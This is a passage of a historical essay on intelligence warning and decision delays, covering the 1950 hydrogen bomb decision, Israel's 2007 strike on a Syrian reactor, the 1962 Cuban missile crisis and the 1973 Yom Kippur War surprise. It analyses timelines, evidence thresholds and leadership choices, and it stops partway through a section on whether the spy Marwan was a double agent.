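The AEC first turned to its General Advisory Committee of scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer. The committee could not meet until the last weekend of October because the physicist Enrico Fermi was in Italy. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort. Oppenheimer (1949) sent their case to Lilienthal in *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb*. It was partly technical. They gave the weapon a better than even chance of working within five years, but thought that only a full test could show whether it worked. Six of them wrote that it should never be built, because there was no limit to its power and it might become "a weapon of genocide". They rejected the view that the United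 States had to build it in case the Soviets did, arguing that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

Five weeks after the announcement, Fermi and Isidor Rabi dissented from the majority on one point. They wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, since existing instruments, which had already detected the Soviet test, would very probably detect a test by another power.

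Supporters of building the hydrogen bomb argued from what would happen if only the Soviets had it. The Joint Chiefs called that prospect "intolerable". McMahon, in a letter of some 5,000 words to Truman, denied any moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did equal damage. Much of the disagreement was about whether American restraint would influence Moscow. Intelligence could not settle this, because the Americans had almost no evidence about Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb. In *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), the memorandum Lilienthal delivered to Truman on 9 November, the AEC said only that the Russians knew the ideas and could probably build the weapon in about the time the Americans would need. Three commissioners advised against development. Strauss and Gordon Dean proposed a secret approach to Moscow first, and development if that failed.

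Truman waited nine days and then passed the question to a committee of Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal. The three did not meet until 22 December, and they reached no conclusion that day. Their staffs had spent much of the interval arguing about the Super's military value. The AEC gave the Defense Department its technical data but, according to Hewlett and Duncan, received almost no military estimates in return. The Joint Chiefs answered the scientists' objections in a paper of 13 January. Truman treated the paper as confidential advice, so Lilienthal could not show it to the scientists, and they had no chance to reply.

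By then the debate was public. A senator had mentioned the Super on television in November, the *New York Times* had put the dispute on its front page in January, and McMahon's committee was about to send the president its own recommendation. On 31 January 1950 the three advisers arrived at the White House at about 12:35 and left Truman's office before 12:45. When Lilienthal began to explain his reservations, Truman interrupted to say that there was now so much excitement that he had no choice but to go ahead.

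Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb 130 days after announcing the Soviet test, and the last meeting took under ten minutes. It is hard to show that an earlier decision would have produced the bomb sooner. His order was to find out whether the weapon was possible. Los Alamos had been waiting for a new computer to run the calculations and had already planned experiments for its 1951 tests. The AEC told the laboratory to proceed on the day of the decision, and the first full-scale test followed 33 months later, on 1 November 1952. Two days after the decision, the Defense Department's representative admitted that the military had not yet stated a requirement for the weapon. York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory, reviewed the advisers' report when the government declassified it and judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that their opposition had been basically correct.

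A broader response took longer still. NSC 68, an interagency report, called for a huge increase in military spending to offset the Soviet bomb. It was dated 14 April 1950, 203 days after the announcement, and Truman delayed approving the programme until after North Korea had invaded the South.

### Syria's reactor, found before it was finished

In 2007 Israel and the United States discovered a Syrian nuclear project before it could produce anything, which gave them a chance to act that the Americans did not have in 1949. The building stood near the Euphrates in the desert of eastern Syria. Its plain outer walls and roof concealed a reactor of the type that North Korea had used to make plutonium for its bombs. Construction had begun in about 2001. When US intelligence officials finally briefed Congress and the press in April 2008, they said they had suspected nuclear dealings between Syria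 and North Korea for years. They had also noticed the building on satellite images but could not tell what it was for.

Israel supplied the missing evidence. According to most published accounts, agents of Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, copied files in early March 2007 from a computer belonging to the head of Syria's atomic energy commission while he was in Vienna. The files included photographs taken inside the building, which showed parts of a reactor under construction. The Israelis now recognized what the building was, perhaps six years after construction began. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert learned of the discovery within days.

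Meir Dagan, the head of Mossad, took the photographs to the White House that spring. Vice President Dick Cheney's memoir puts the visit in April, but Elliott Abrams, a White House adviser on the Middle East, remembered it as mid-May. American analysts then spent several weeks checking that the photographs were genuine and matched the building in their own satellite images.

President George W. Bush reports in his memoir *Decision Points* (2010) that by June the analysts had high confidence that the building was a nuclear reactor, but only low confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons programme, because they could not find the other facilities a bomb would require. A reactor of this kind makes plutonium inside its fuel, and a separate plant has to extract the plutonium before anyone can shape it into a weapon. The analysts had found no such plant. But they saw no sign that the reactor would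 generate electricity, and it was poorly suited to research.

Bush and his advisers considered three options. The first was an American airstrike, which could easily destroy the building but would mean bombing a sovereign country without warning. The second was to send a covert team with explosives, but the team might not get in and out alive. The third was to show the evidence to allies, expose the reactor publicly and demand that Syria dismantle it under international inspection, with the threat of force in reserve. Vice President Cheney argued for an American strike. He later wrote that nobody raised a hand when Bush asked whether anyone else in the room agreed with the vice president. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, and Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, preferred diplomacy. The United States was fighting in Iraq, which it had invaded in 2003 partly because of intelligence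 about weapons that did not exist.

In mid-July Olmert phoned Bush and asked him to bomb the reactor. Bush replied that he could not justify an attack unless his intelligence agencies said the reactor was part of a weapons programme, and offered the diplomatic plan. Olmert called this very disturbing. The Israelis feared that publicity would warn President Bashar al-Assad, who could then drag out the talks, bring in air defences or hurry to start the reactor. By Bush's account, Olmert did not ask for permission to act alone and Bush did not give it.

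Israel's security cabinet authorised an attack on 5 September, and aircraft destroyed the building shortly after midnight, early on the 6th. Six months had passed since the photographs reached Olmert, and about eight weeks since Bush's refusal. The air force was able to strike within hours of the decision because it had planned the raid over the summer. Israel said nothing in public, partly because humiliating Assad might have driven him to retaliate, and he did not retaliate. Syria cleared the ruins and put up another building on the site. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, concluded that the destroyed building was very likely an undeclared reactor.

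### How much proof a preventive strike needs

Bush and Olmert had the same photographs but wanted different proof. Olmert was satisfied once he knew that the building was a reactor and that it was secret, while Bush also wanted his agencies to confirm what it was for.

Two reasonable leaders could disagree about whether to strike, as a simple calculation shows. Let *p* be the probability that the project is meant to produce a weapon. Let *B* be the net harm that a strike prevents if the project is for a weapon, and *C* the harm that a strike does if it is not. Striking is better than leaving the project alone when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). A leader who thinks missing a weapon is nine times as bad as a mistaken attack should strike if *p* is above 10 per cent, while one who thinks they are equally bad should strike only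 if *p* is above 50 per cent.

Israel shares a border with Syria, so *B* was very large for Olmert. For Bush, *C* included another war in the Middle East and another intelligence failure after Iraq. He also believed that diplomacy might stop the reactor, which lowered *B*, because *B* includes only harm that milder measures would not have prevented. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether exposing the reactor would stop it, which photographs could not settle.

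The analysts' "low confidence" was also easy to misread. In American intelligence reports, confidence describes how good the evidence is, and an analyst can have low confidence in a judgement that is still probably true. The officials who briefed the press in 2008 could offer no convincing peaceful purpose for the reactor. A president who treats low confidence as low probability will wait when the calculation might favour acting. Bush's stricter test is still defensible, because leaders can talk themselves into a high *p*, as they had over Iraq, and requiring evidence for each part of a programme guards against that.

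Evidence about an unfinished project is incomplete. Analysts may have failed to find a plant for extracting plutonium because Syria had hidden it well, had not built one yet, or never intended to. Only waiting could show which explanation was right, but once the reactor was operating, bombing it could have spread radioactive material near the Euphrates. The last safe date for a strike might therefore have passed before analysts had proof. Governments could face the same problem with a rival's unfinished AI project.

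In 1949, by contrast, waiting helped. Within a fortnight the evidence grew from two filter papers to more than 500 samples, and the British and the Navy tested the conclusion independently. The Soviet test had already happened, so delay could not make it worse. An error would have embarrassed Truman, but he was not planning to bomb anyone because of the finding. Johnson could therefore hold on to the remaining 5 per cent of doubt with little harm to the country.

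If the CIA had believed the calcium reports in 1947, Truman would have faced a decision closer to Bush's about whether to strike. The shipments were good evidence that the Soviets were making uranium metal on a large scale, and the analysts even inferred that the Soviets were building two reactors. But nobody had seen a reactor, let alone a weapon, and the Soviet army could have responded to a strike by marching into Western Europe. Earlier recognition would hardly have justified a strike, but it would have given Truman two more years to prepare for a Soviet bomb.

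## The Cuban missile crisis, 1962: from agent reports to the naval quarantine

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. As with Syria's reactor 45 years later, the work was unfinished, so President John F. Kennedy still had some choice about how to stop it. He took four days to settle on a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. By then the first missile equipment had been on the island for about six weeks.

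A month after the discovery, Lehman (1962) reconstructed those weeks for the agency's director in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*. The dates up to 16 October come mainly from this memorandum.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 or 8 September | A Soviet freighter lands the first large missile equipment |
| 12 September | A witness in Havana sees a convoy carrying long objects under canvas |
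| 17 September | Another witness sees a convoy heading for San Cristóbal, in the west |
| 21 September | The CIA distributes the Havana report |
| 27 September | The San Cristóbal report reaches the CIA |
| 1–3 October | Analysts ask for photographs of the San Cristóbal area |
| 9 October | A White House committee recommends a flight, and Kennedy approves it |
| 14 October | A U-2 spy plane photographs the area |
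| 15 October | Photo interpreters identify medium-range missiles |
| 16 October | Kennedy hears the news |
| 20 October | Kennedy chooses a blockade |
| 22 October | Kennedy announces it on television |
| 24 October | The quarantine takes effect |

### Two convoys and a target card

Soviet ships began unloading weapons in late July. On 29 August a U-2 photographed sites for the SA-2, an anti-aircraft missile that could shoot the plane down. The plane passed over western Cuba too early to photograph any larger missiles.

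The witness to the Havana convoy later fled to the United States. At an interrogation centre near Miami, the witness said the objects looked like the SS-4, a Soviet missile with a range of about 1,100 nautical miles. Absher, then a junior CIA analyst working on Cuba, recalls in *Mind-Sets and Missiles* (2009) that the witness even drew the tail fin accurately. The San Cristóbal report matched this account in so many details that analysts tentatively concluded both people had seen the same convoy.

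They then prepared a target card, a form requesting photographs of a particular place, which asked for a search for SS-4s in an area bounded by four towns. Lehman credits the two refugees for the card. Absher gives more credit to a Cuban agent, as does Holland (2005) in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*. The agent had reported "very secret and important work" near San Cristóbal in a letter in secret writing. The letter named the same four towns, so the card evidently drew on it too.

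The first sign came much earlier, on 11 April, when the Americans intercepted a personal message to a Russian in Cuba who had previously been at a Soviet missile test range. Kennedy learned of the missiles 188 days later, but nobody could have inferred them from that message alone. It is fairer to measure the delay from 21 September, when analysts received the refugee's description of the SS-4, 25 days before Kennedy learned of the missiles.

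### Why analysts doubted the witnesses

The CIA's files held 211 reports of missile activity in Cuba from before 1962. All were either false or mistaken accounts of something else. Some observers had reported Soviet weapons, including intercontinental missiles, before the Soviet Union had sent any to Cuba.

Doubt was a reasonable response to that record. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, estimates the chance that the next report is right by adding one imaginary correct report and one incorrect one to the past results. With none correct out of 211, the estimate is 1 in 213, or about half of one per cent.

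By September, however, that figure was too pessimistic. Keeley (2022), in *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, points out that there were no ballistic missiles on the island before that month, so the earlier reports could not have been right. They showed how often people mistook other things for missiles, but not how accurately people would describe real ones. The convoy reports also contained details that most earlier reports had lacked, and they arrived during the largest Soviet arms shipment Cuba had ever received.

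The shipment made the offensive missiles harder to identify. The CIA distributed more than 800 reports on events inside Cuba in September, and many of them described SA-2s. Untrained observers could not easily tell these anti-aircraft missiles from offensive ones. Accurate reports of defensive missiles provided an innocent explanation for almost any long object on a trailer, much as accurate signs of a Japanese attack on Malaya had drawn attention away from Pearl Harbor.

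Between 31 May and 5 October, interpreters checked 138 reports against aerial photographs. Only three described missile activity that they could not link to anti-aircraft or coastal-defence weapons, and photographs ruled out all three. The method was sound as long as the interpreters kept receiving new photographs.

### McCone against the estimate

Before there was any direct evidence, John McCone, the Republican businessman who ran the CIA, suspected that the Soviets were putting medium-range missiles in Cuba. He raised the possibility at a meeting on 10 August and again with Kennedy later that month. After the SA-2s appeared, he argued that the Soviets would not build such costly defences unless they had something valuable to hide. He spent most of September on his honeymoon on the French Riviera and pressed the point in cables to his deputy, General Marshall Carter.

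On 19 September the intelligence agencies sent Kennedy a formal estimate that came to the opposite conclusion. They acknowledged that missiles in Cuba would be militarily useful to the Soviets, but judged that putting them there would be "incompatible with Soviet policy as we presently estimate it". They reasoned that the Soviet Union had never based such missiles abroad, even in Eastern Europe, and would expect a dangerous American reaction. Absher remembers that shortly before the estimate's release Sherman Kent, who was in charge of it, asked each member of his staff for an opinion, and none sided with McCone.

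Lehman called the judgement about Soviet willingness to take risks "gravely in error". He thought the analysts had given too little weight to the speed of the build-up and to the likelihood that Soviet crews were manning the new sites. The analysts also had a recent example of Soviet boldness. That summer, during Indonesia's dispute with the Netherlands over western New Guinea, Soviet crews had taken six submarines on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command.

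McCone's reasoning was only partly right. According to Holland, the Soviets meant the SA-2s to protect the missiles from air attack, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought camouflage would hide the missiles from cameras. McCone's theory also implied that the missiles would come only after the air defences were working. Lehman found that senior officials always assumed this when they discussed the danger, which suggested they still had time. But the first missile equipment landed around 7 September, the day McCone sent his first cable.

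Officials who feared another invasion of Cuba also distrusted McCone's motives for giving the warning, because in August he had suggested faking a provocation against the American base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Fidel Castro. Kent later doubted that McCone could have won the argument even if he had stayed in Washington, because the president's leading experts on the Soviet Union disagreed with him.

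### Where the 34 days went

Kennedy heard about the missiles 34 days after the convoy passed through Havana.

| Step | Dates | Days | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the Havana sighting to a report in Washington | 12–21 September | 9 | The witness had to escape and reach an interrogator |
| Until a matching report arrived | 21–27 September | 6 | Slow communication from Cuba |
| Until the target card was ready | 27 September–3 October | 6 | Analysis |
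| Until Kennedy approved a flight | 3–9 October | 6 | Approval procedures |
| Until the flight | 9–14 October | 5 | Mainly cloud |
| Until Kennedy heard the result | 14–16 October | 2 | Developing and studying the film |

The delay in getting reports out of Cuba would have been the hardest to shorten. Agents wrote letters in secret ink, and refugees could say nothing until they had left the island. On 9 September, one agent heard Castro's personal pilot boast of ramps for intermediate-range rockets, and the CIA distributed the report 11 days later.

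The limits on U-2 flights have no row of their own because they overlapped with the other delays. On 10 September Secretary of State Dean Rusk and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, met CIA officials to discuss the flights. A U-2 had strayed over Soviet territory on 30 August, and China had just brought down another. Rusk feared that losing one over Cuba would cause an international uproar. The CIA wanted two long flights over the parts of the island that the last two missions had missed. It got four short ones instead, two of them offshore, and all four avoided the known SA-2 sites. The CIA had to promise that they would, though nobody issued a written ban on flying near the sites.

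This decision does not fully explain why it took a month to find the missiles, although Holland blames it for the delay. The CIA's own proposal would not have covered San Cristóbal either. The U-2 had photographed the area on 29 August, and nobody at the meeting saw an urgent need to go back. The routine from that spring, when U-2s crossed the whole island twice a month, would have worked better. The new programme's first successful flight was on 26 September. A plane following the old route that day might have found the missiles 18 days sooner, if the sky over western Cuba was clear.

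Cloudy weather caused much of the remaining delay. The four flights took 26 days to complete, and on 20 of those days it was too cloudy over the areas that the planes still had to cover. The decision of 10 September lengthened this delay, since four short flights needed more clear days than two long ones. Holland adds that Kennedy always wanted the CIA to finish the approved flights before it asked for more.

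When McCone returned, he saw a map showing how little of Cuba the planes had covered since early September. On 4 October he objected to the limits on flights before the committee that oversaw covert operations against Cuba. A State Department official persuaded the committee to wait for a study of alternatives, which took until the 9th. Lehman blamed the delay on paperwork designed years earlier for flights over the Soviet Union. Distrust of the CIA also complicated the request for a flight. Holland reports that CIA officers asked the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, to submit it because they feared the White House would discount a request from them.

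At the meeting on 9 October, an air force colonel put the chance of losing a U-2 over Cuba at one in six. The committee recommended a single quick flight over western Cuba, and Kennedy agreed. Cloud delayed the flight until at least the 12th. That day the air force took over the mission from the CIA, because a military pilot would make a better cover story if the plane was lost. Holland thinks training the new pilot added to the delay, but Lehman found no evidence that the transfer caused any delay.

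Publishing rules also help explain the delay. From mid-August, CIA analysts had to check any report of a missile base against photographs before publishing it. The heads of the intelligence agencies later barred unapproved items on offensive weapons from their regular publications, because a leak might force the president to act. Lehman estimated that without the ban, Kennedy might have heard about suspicious activity near San Cristóbal at most slightly more than a week earlier.

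Secrecy around the flights made the ban more harmful. Few analysts working on Cuba were cleared to know where the U-2s were going. The rest held back reports while they waited for photographs of western Cuba, unaware that no plane had gone there. Absher recalls that his colleagues assumed the planes had flown over the area and found nothing.

On 23 October the president's advisers discussed how to explain the late discovery. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council*, they agreed that the Soviets had built the sites very quickly. That was true, but aerial photography could have detected missile equipment at San Cristóbal as early as 17 September, four weeks before it did.

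### Six days in secret

Interpreters identified the missiles shortly before 4 p.m. on 15 October. Bundy heard that evening and decided to let the president sleep, because nothing could be done before morning and a hurried late meeting might have given the secret away.

Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and British intelligence, had already photographed the missiles' operating manuals in Moscow. By comparing the manuals with new aerial photographs, American analysts could estimate when each site would be ready to fire, and therefore how much time the government had to respond.

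On the first day most of the discussion was about bombing, and Kennedy leaned towards an air strike. His advisers disagreed about its size. The Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff would rather have done nothing than bomb only the medium-range missiles. That evening Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, presented three options.

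Kennedy kept to his public schedule so that Moscow would not realise what he knew. Naftali, Zelikow and May (2001), who edited his secret recordings, note that he made a campaign trip to Connecticut on the 17th. The next day he listened calmly while Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, assured him that there would be no offensive missiles in Cuba.

Opinion moved towards a blockade over the following days. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, argued that a surprise attack would be contrary to American traditions. He said, as quoted in The New York Review of Books, that his brother was not going to be "the Tojo of the 1960s", a reference to the Japanese prime minister at the time of Pearl Harbor. There was also the practical argument that a blockade would leave bombing available later, while bombing first would rule out a gentler start.

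By midday on 20 October, both of the main plans began with a blockade. The Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20* describe one that led to an air strike after three days and another that led to negotiations. Kennedy chose between them at a meeting from 2:30 to 5:10 that afternoon, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962). Bundy and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, still wanted to begin with an air strike. According to a new intelligence estimate, a blockade would not put the Soviets under immediate pressure to respond with force. Kennedy ordered the blockade and told the armed forces to be ready for an air strike by Monday or Tuesday, so he postponed part of the decision.

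The next day Taylor recommended bombing on Monday morning without warning. But he and McNamara estimated that a strike would destroy only 90 per cent of the missiles, and Kennedy kept to the blockade.

Kennedy did not consult the main allied leaders before he decided. American envoys informed them on 22 October, the day of his speech, according to Kent's *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (1972). Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, saw the evidence about eleven hours before Kennedy spoke. Charles de Gaulle of France had about seven hours' notice, Konrad Adenauer of West Germany had five, and John Diefenbaker of Canada and the NATO Council had two. British intelligence officials visiting Washington had received a briefing on the 19th, so the British government knew something in advance. Absher reports that when de Gaulle asked Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state, whether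 he had come to consult or to inform, Acheson said he had come to inform.

Macmillan wondered whether it would have been better to give Khrushchev a private ultimatum. Macmillan's written reply arrived in time for a meeting at 3 p.m., four hours before the speech. The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 507th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) record Kennedy's remark that the reply contained the best argument for taking no action. Consultation before the decision would have brought that argument into the debate, but it would also have added days and made a leak more likely.

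Kennedy signed the quarantine order on 23 October, after the Organization of American States had endorsed it. The armed forces were already on a higher nuclear alert. The order took effect the next day, but its first results came on the evening of the 23rd, when the National Security Agency reported that Soviet ships suspected of carrying missiles had changed course. Execution time was therefore about three days from the decision and one from the speech. The navy did not board a ship until the 26th, and Kennedy picked one that was not Soviet-owned to give Moscow less reason to retaliate.

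The blockade could stop new shipments but not remove the missiles already in Cuba, and work on the sites continued. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw them. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

### A week earlier or a week later

Raymond Garthoff, a historian of the crisis whom Holland quotes, thought that finding the missiles a week or two earlier in October would not have changed the situation Kennedy faced. The shipping dates support him, since equipment for the second group of medium-range sites had probably landed by 22 September, so a blockade at the start of October would have been too late to keep those missiles out. Kennedy also needed only four days to choose a response, and if he had used the extra time from an earlier discovery, he would have had to keep the secret for longer.

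Holland replies that it is more important to ask what would have happened if the discovery had come later. If cloud or caution had delayed it by another week to ten days, Kennedy would have learned about the missiles when some were already ready to fire. He would also have been closer to the congressional elections of 6 November, with less time to negotiate. Holland thinks Kennedy might have had to accept a public trade for the missiles in Turkey, or found it harder to avoid using force.

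Both of them could be right, since an extra week is worth more to a leader who has almost no time than to one who already has enough. Holland's argument is weakest on how operational missiles would have affected Kennedy's decision. Kennedy learned from the 20 October estimate that 16 launchers might already be ready to fire, yet that afternoon he chose the blockade instead of an attack. But he had had four days to think by then, and in Holland's scenario he would have had none.

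In *Thirteen Days*, his memoir of the crisis, Robert Kennedy (1969) wrote that if the group had had to decide in 24 hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks". He also thought secrecy was essential because it let the advisers argue and change their minds in private.

The memoir should be read with some caution. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) identifies it as the source of an unduly heroic picture of him, and Holland notes that it wrongly says no one had warned the president about missiles. But the other records support what he says about the value of time. A 24-hour limit would have expired on the morning of 17 October, when an air strike was still a leading option. The president would not yet have had the estimate of how Moscow would react to a blockade, or the warning from Taylor and McNamara that bombing might leave some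 of the missiles intact.

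## Israel surprised twice: October 1973 and October 2023

On 6 October 1973, Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, had about ten hours' warning that Egypt and Syria were going to attack, whereas Kennedy had six days to deal with the missiles in Cuba before he had to speak in public. Egypt and Syria wanted to recover the Sinai peninsula and the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in the Six-Day War of 1967. After 19 days of fighting, Israel had the upper hand but had lost more than 2,500 soldiers. On 7 October 2023, Israel's prime minister had no warning before Hamas, the Palestinian movement that ruled the Gaza Strip, attacked southern Israel and killed more than 1,200 people.

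### The "conception"

Israel held its borders with a small regular army and relied on reservists, who needed time to report for duty and reach the front. Military Intelligence, a branch of the army, was responsible for warning of war and was the only body that assessed intelligence for the government; the Mossad only collected it. On 18 April 1973 the head of Military Intelligence, General Eli Zeira, assured Meir and her advisers that he would give several days' notice. Uri Bar-Joseph writes in *Between Two Failures*, an article in the Israeli army's journal, that the army based its plans on this promise and that Military Intelligence expected to give four to six days' notice. Zeira later told investigators that he had promised to detect preparations for war, not the intentions of Arab leaders.

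His confidence came from a belief that Egypt would not start a war until it had long-range aircraft that could hit Israel's air bases, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this belief the "conception". It was a reasonable inference from good sources. Egypt's generals doubted that they could retake Sinai while Israel controlled the air, and Mossad agents in Egypt had reported this.

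The belief became outdated in late October 1972, when President Anwar Sadat told his commanders he would go to war without waiting for more weapons. He settled for the smaller aim of crossing the Suez Canal and holding a strip of land under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles. The Mossad learned of the decision within days from Ashraf Marwan, who had been spying for Israel since 1970. Marwan was a close aide to Sadat and the previous president's son-in-law. The Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes a consultation at which Meir's circle took the possibility seriously enough to discuss a small war. Zeira and the head of his Egyptian branch still refused to believe that Egypt would fight without the aircraft.

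A false alarm made them more confident. In April 1973 Marwan and other agents reported that Egypt and Syria would attack in mid-May. The army went on an expensive alert, Zeira judged war very unlikely, and no attack came. According to Bar-Joseph, Sadat had postponed it because the Syrians wanted stronger air defences first. Meron Medzini, then Meir's spokesman, gives two other reasons in *Revisiting the Hussein Warning to Golda Meir* (Middle East Institute, New Delhi): the Arab leaders had hopes for a coming American-Soviet summit, and they had noticed the Israeli alert. If Medzini is right, the alert helped prevent a war but made the people who had called for it look wrong.

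That autumn the analysts found an innocent explanation for each new sign. They attributed the Egyptian build-up to an exercise, and the Syrian one to anger over an air battle on 13 September in which Israel had shot down a dozen Syrian fighters. When some signs no longer fitted an exercise, they suggested that Egypt was afraid of an Israeli attack. Each explanation was plausible, but the analysts kept needing new ones. They were also sure they knew what Sadat intended, so they did not treat troop movements as evidence of it.

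Zeira had a safeguard in case he was wrong: two listening devices that Israel had hidden near the southern end of the canal to pick up calls between Egyptian headquarters. Meir, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan and General David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, knew about the devices and expected them to give warning. Bar-Joseph reports that Zeira refused to switch them on in the days before the war, despite pressure from senior officers, and that the leaders did not know they were off. The leaders also could not get an independent opinion from Washington. Ray Cline, the State Department's intelligence chief, said afterwards that "we were brainwashed by the Israelis, who brainwashed themselves", according to documents published by the National Security Archive.

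### Eleven days of signs

| Israeli time | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 September | Sadat chooses 6 October for the attack, and King Hussein of Jordan warns Meir |
| 1 October | Egypt begins its exercise, and Lieutenant Siman-Tov writes his first paper |
| 3 October | Siman-Tov writes his second paper |
| Night of 4–5 October | Soviet families begin leaving Syria and Egypt, and Marwan asks for an urgent meeting |
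| 5 October, morning | Elazar puts the regular army on its highest alert |
| 5 October, 16:45 | Military Intelligence receives a message explaining the Soviet departures |
| 6 October, 03:50 | Meir hears of Marwan's warning by telephone |
| 06:35 | Military Intelligence sends the government its report |
| 08:05 | Meir meets Dayan, Elazar and Zeira |
| 10:15 | Meir sees the American ambassador |
| 12:00 | The full cabinet meets |
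| About 14:00 | Egypt and Syria attack |

Hussein had asked for an urgent meeting and flew secretly to a Mossad guest house near Tel Aviv. He told Meir that the Syrian army was on full war alert and in position to attack. When she asked whether Syria would act alone, he said he thought Egypt would join. She telephoned Dayan during the meeting, and he decided to visit the northern front the next day. Military Intelligence officers listening in were not impressed. It was the king's third warning since April, he gave no date, and nothing had followed the first two.

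Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in the army's Southern Command, argued on 1 October 1973 that the Egyptian deployment along the Suez Canal pointed to war despite the exercise. Two days later he wrote that the exercise could be camouflage for final preparations for war. His superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, left both papers out of the command's intelligence reports because headquarters had already explained the deployment as an exercise.

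Siman-Tov was less isolated than this suggests. By 5 October, five of the six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria at headquarters thought war was certain or highly likely. The leaders did not know this, because they received only Zeira's estimate. Grabo found that usually only a minority of analysts see a crisis coming, but in this case most of the specialists did, and the delay came after they had recognised the danger.

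The Soviet departures troubled Zeira, who had no good explanation for them. On 5 October he told the General Staff that there were more question marks than a day earlier, but he still rated the likelihood of war as "low and even lower than low". Elazar agreed, according to minutes published by Ynet. Elazar still sent all the regular combat units to the front and prepared to call up the reserves. Shmuel Even, in the INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, credits Elazar with managing the risk instead of relying on the estimate, but thinks he and Dayan misjudged how well the regulars could hold out until the reserves arrived.

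The missing explanation reached Military Intelligence that afternoon in an intercepted and deciphered telegram from Iraq's ambassador in Moscow. He reported that the Soviets were leaving because Egypt and Syria had said they were going to war. Gross (2020), in *Declassified*, describes how the officers on duty held the message back that evening because they believed Zeira had ordered it. Zeira told the investigators that he did not remember giving such an order but might have been hoping for more significant messages. The government received the information at 06:35 the next morning, almost fourteen hours after Military Intelligence did. Meir could have begun discussing mobilisation up to fifteen hours earlier.

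### Ten hours' notice

Marwan met Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, in London late on 5 October. In his telegram, which the Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* prints in translation, Zamir wrote that the attack would come on 6 October "towards evening". Marwan put the chance of an attack at 99 per cent, leaving one per cent for Sadat changing his mind. Meir's military secretary woke her at 03:50 with the news.

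According to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, Meir reached her Tel Aviv office at 07:30 and met her advisers at 08:05. By then more than four of the ten hours had passed. Some ministers had to travel in from their kibbutzim, and it was Yom Kippur, the Jewish day of fasting, when most of the country was at home or in synagogue.

Dayan wanted to call up the air force's reserves and two armoured divisions, some 50,000 to 60,000 people. He thought the rest could wait until that night or the next day, because a full mobilisation before a shot had been fired would make Israel look like the aggressor. Elazar wanted 200,000 and, according to the minutes in Ynet's *Morning of Yom Kippur War*, argued that calling up 70,000 would do just as much diplomatic damage. Meir first favoured a gradual call-up and then sided with Elazar, saying that if there was a war Israel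 had to be in the best possible position. Zeira was still not sure that Sadat would attack.

Elazar also proposed a pre-emptive air strike. He said Israel's planes could destroy the Syrian air force at noon and then operate freely against the Syrian army. Dayan opposed striking "even five minutes beforehand". Meir was tempted but decided against it because Israel would soon need American weapons, and Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, had advised two successive Israeli ambassadors that Israel should never appear to have started a war. Better intelligence would hardly have changed her mind, since her objection would have applied even if the attack had been certain. Bush and Olmert's disagreement over Syria's reactor was different, because it arose partly from Bush wanting more proof.

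At 10:15 she told the American ambassador that Israel would not strike first, and asked Washington to tell Egypt and Syria that Israel knew their plans. Marwan had suggested something similar, because he thought publishing the plan might persuade the Egyptians to call off the attack. Kissinger passed her promise to the Soviets and the Egyptians and told an Israeli diplomat that the United States had given a commitment on Israel's behalf. When the full cabinet met at noon, the decision not to strike first was already irreversible, and several ministers were only then learning that war was likely.

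Dayan told the cabinet to expect the attack at 18:00. Meir had just said that it might come at 16:00 when the ministers heard the siren. The attack came at about 14:00, four hours earlier than the army expected. The army had been promised four to six days' notice and got about ten hours. That was not enough time to bring most of the reserves to the front, even if the cabinet had known when the attack would start.

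In April 1974 the commission of inquiry led by Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court, blamed Zeira and his head of research for their rigid faith in the conception. It also held Elazar responsible and recommended that all three lose their posts. According to the Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*, the commission cleared Dayan and praised Meir for ordering full mobilisation. Elazar protested that the commission had judged him and Dayan by different standards. His complaint had merit, because on the morning of the attack he had asked for more reservists than Dayan wanted to call up.

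### Whether Marwan was a double agent

Zeira later argued that Marwan had worked for Egypt all along. On this view, Marwan's early reports led Israel to believe in the conception, his false alarm in the spring made the analysts sceptical, and his last warning came too late to do much good and gave the wrong hour. One detail in the telegram seems to support Zeira. Marwan had gone to Libya on 3 October to arrange for Egyptian ships and airliners to shelter there, so he knew more than two days before Meir did that something was coming.

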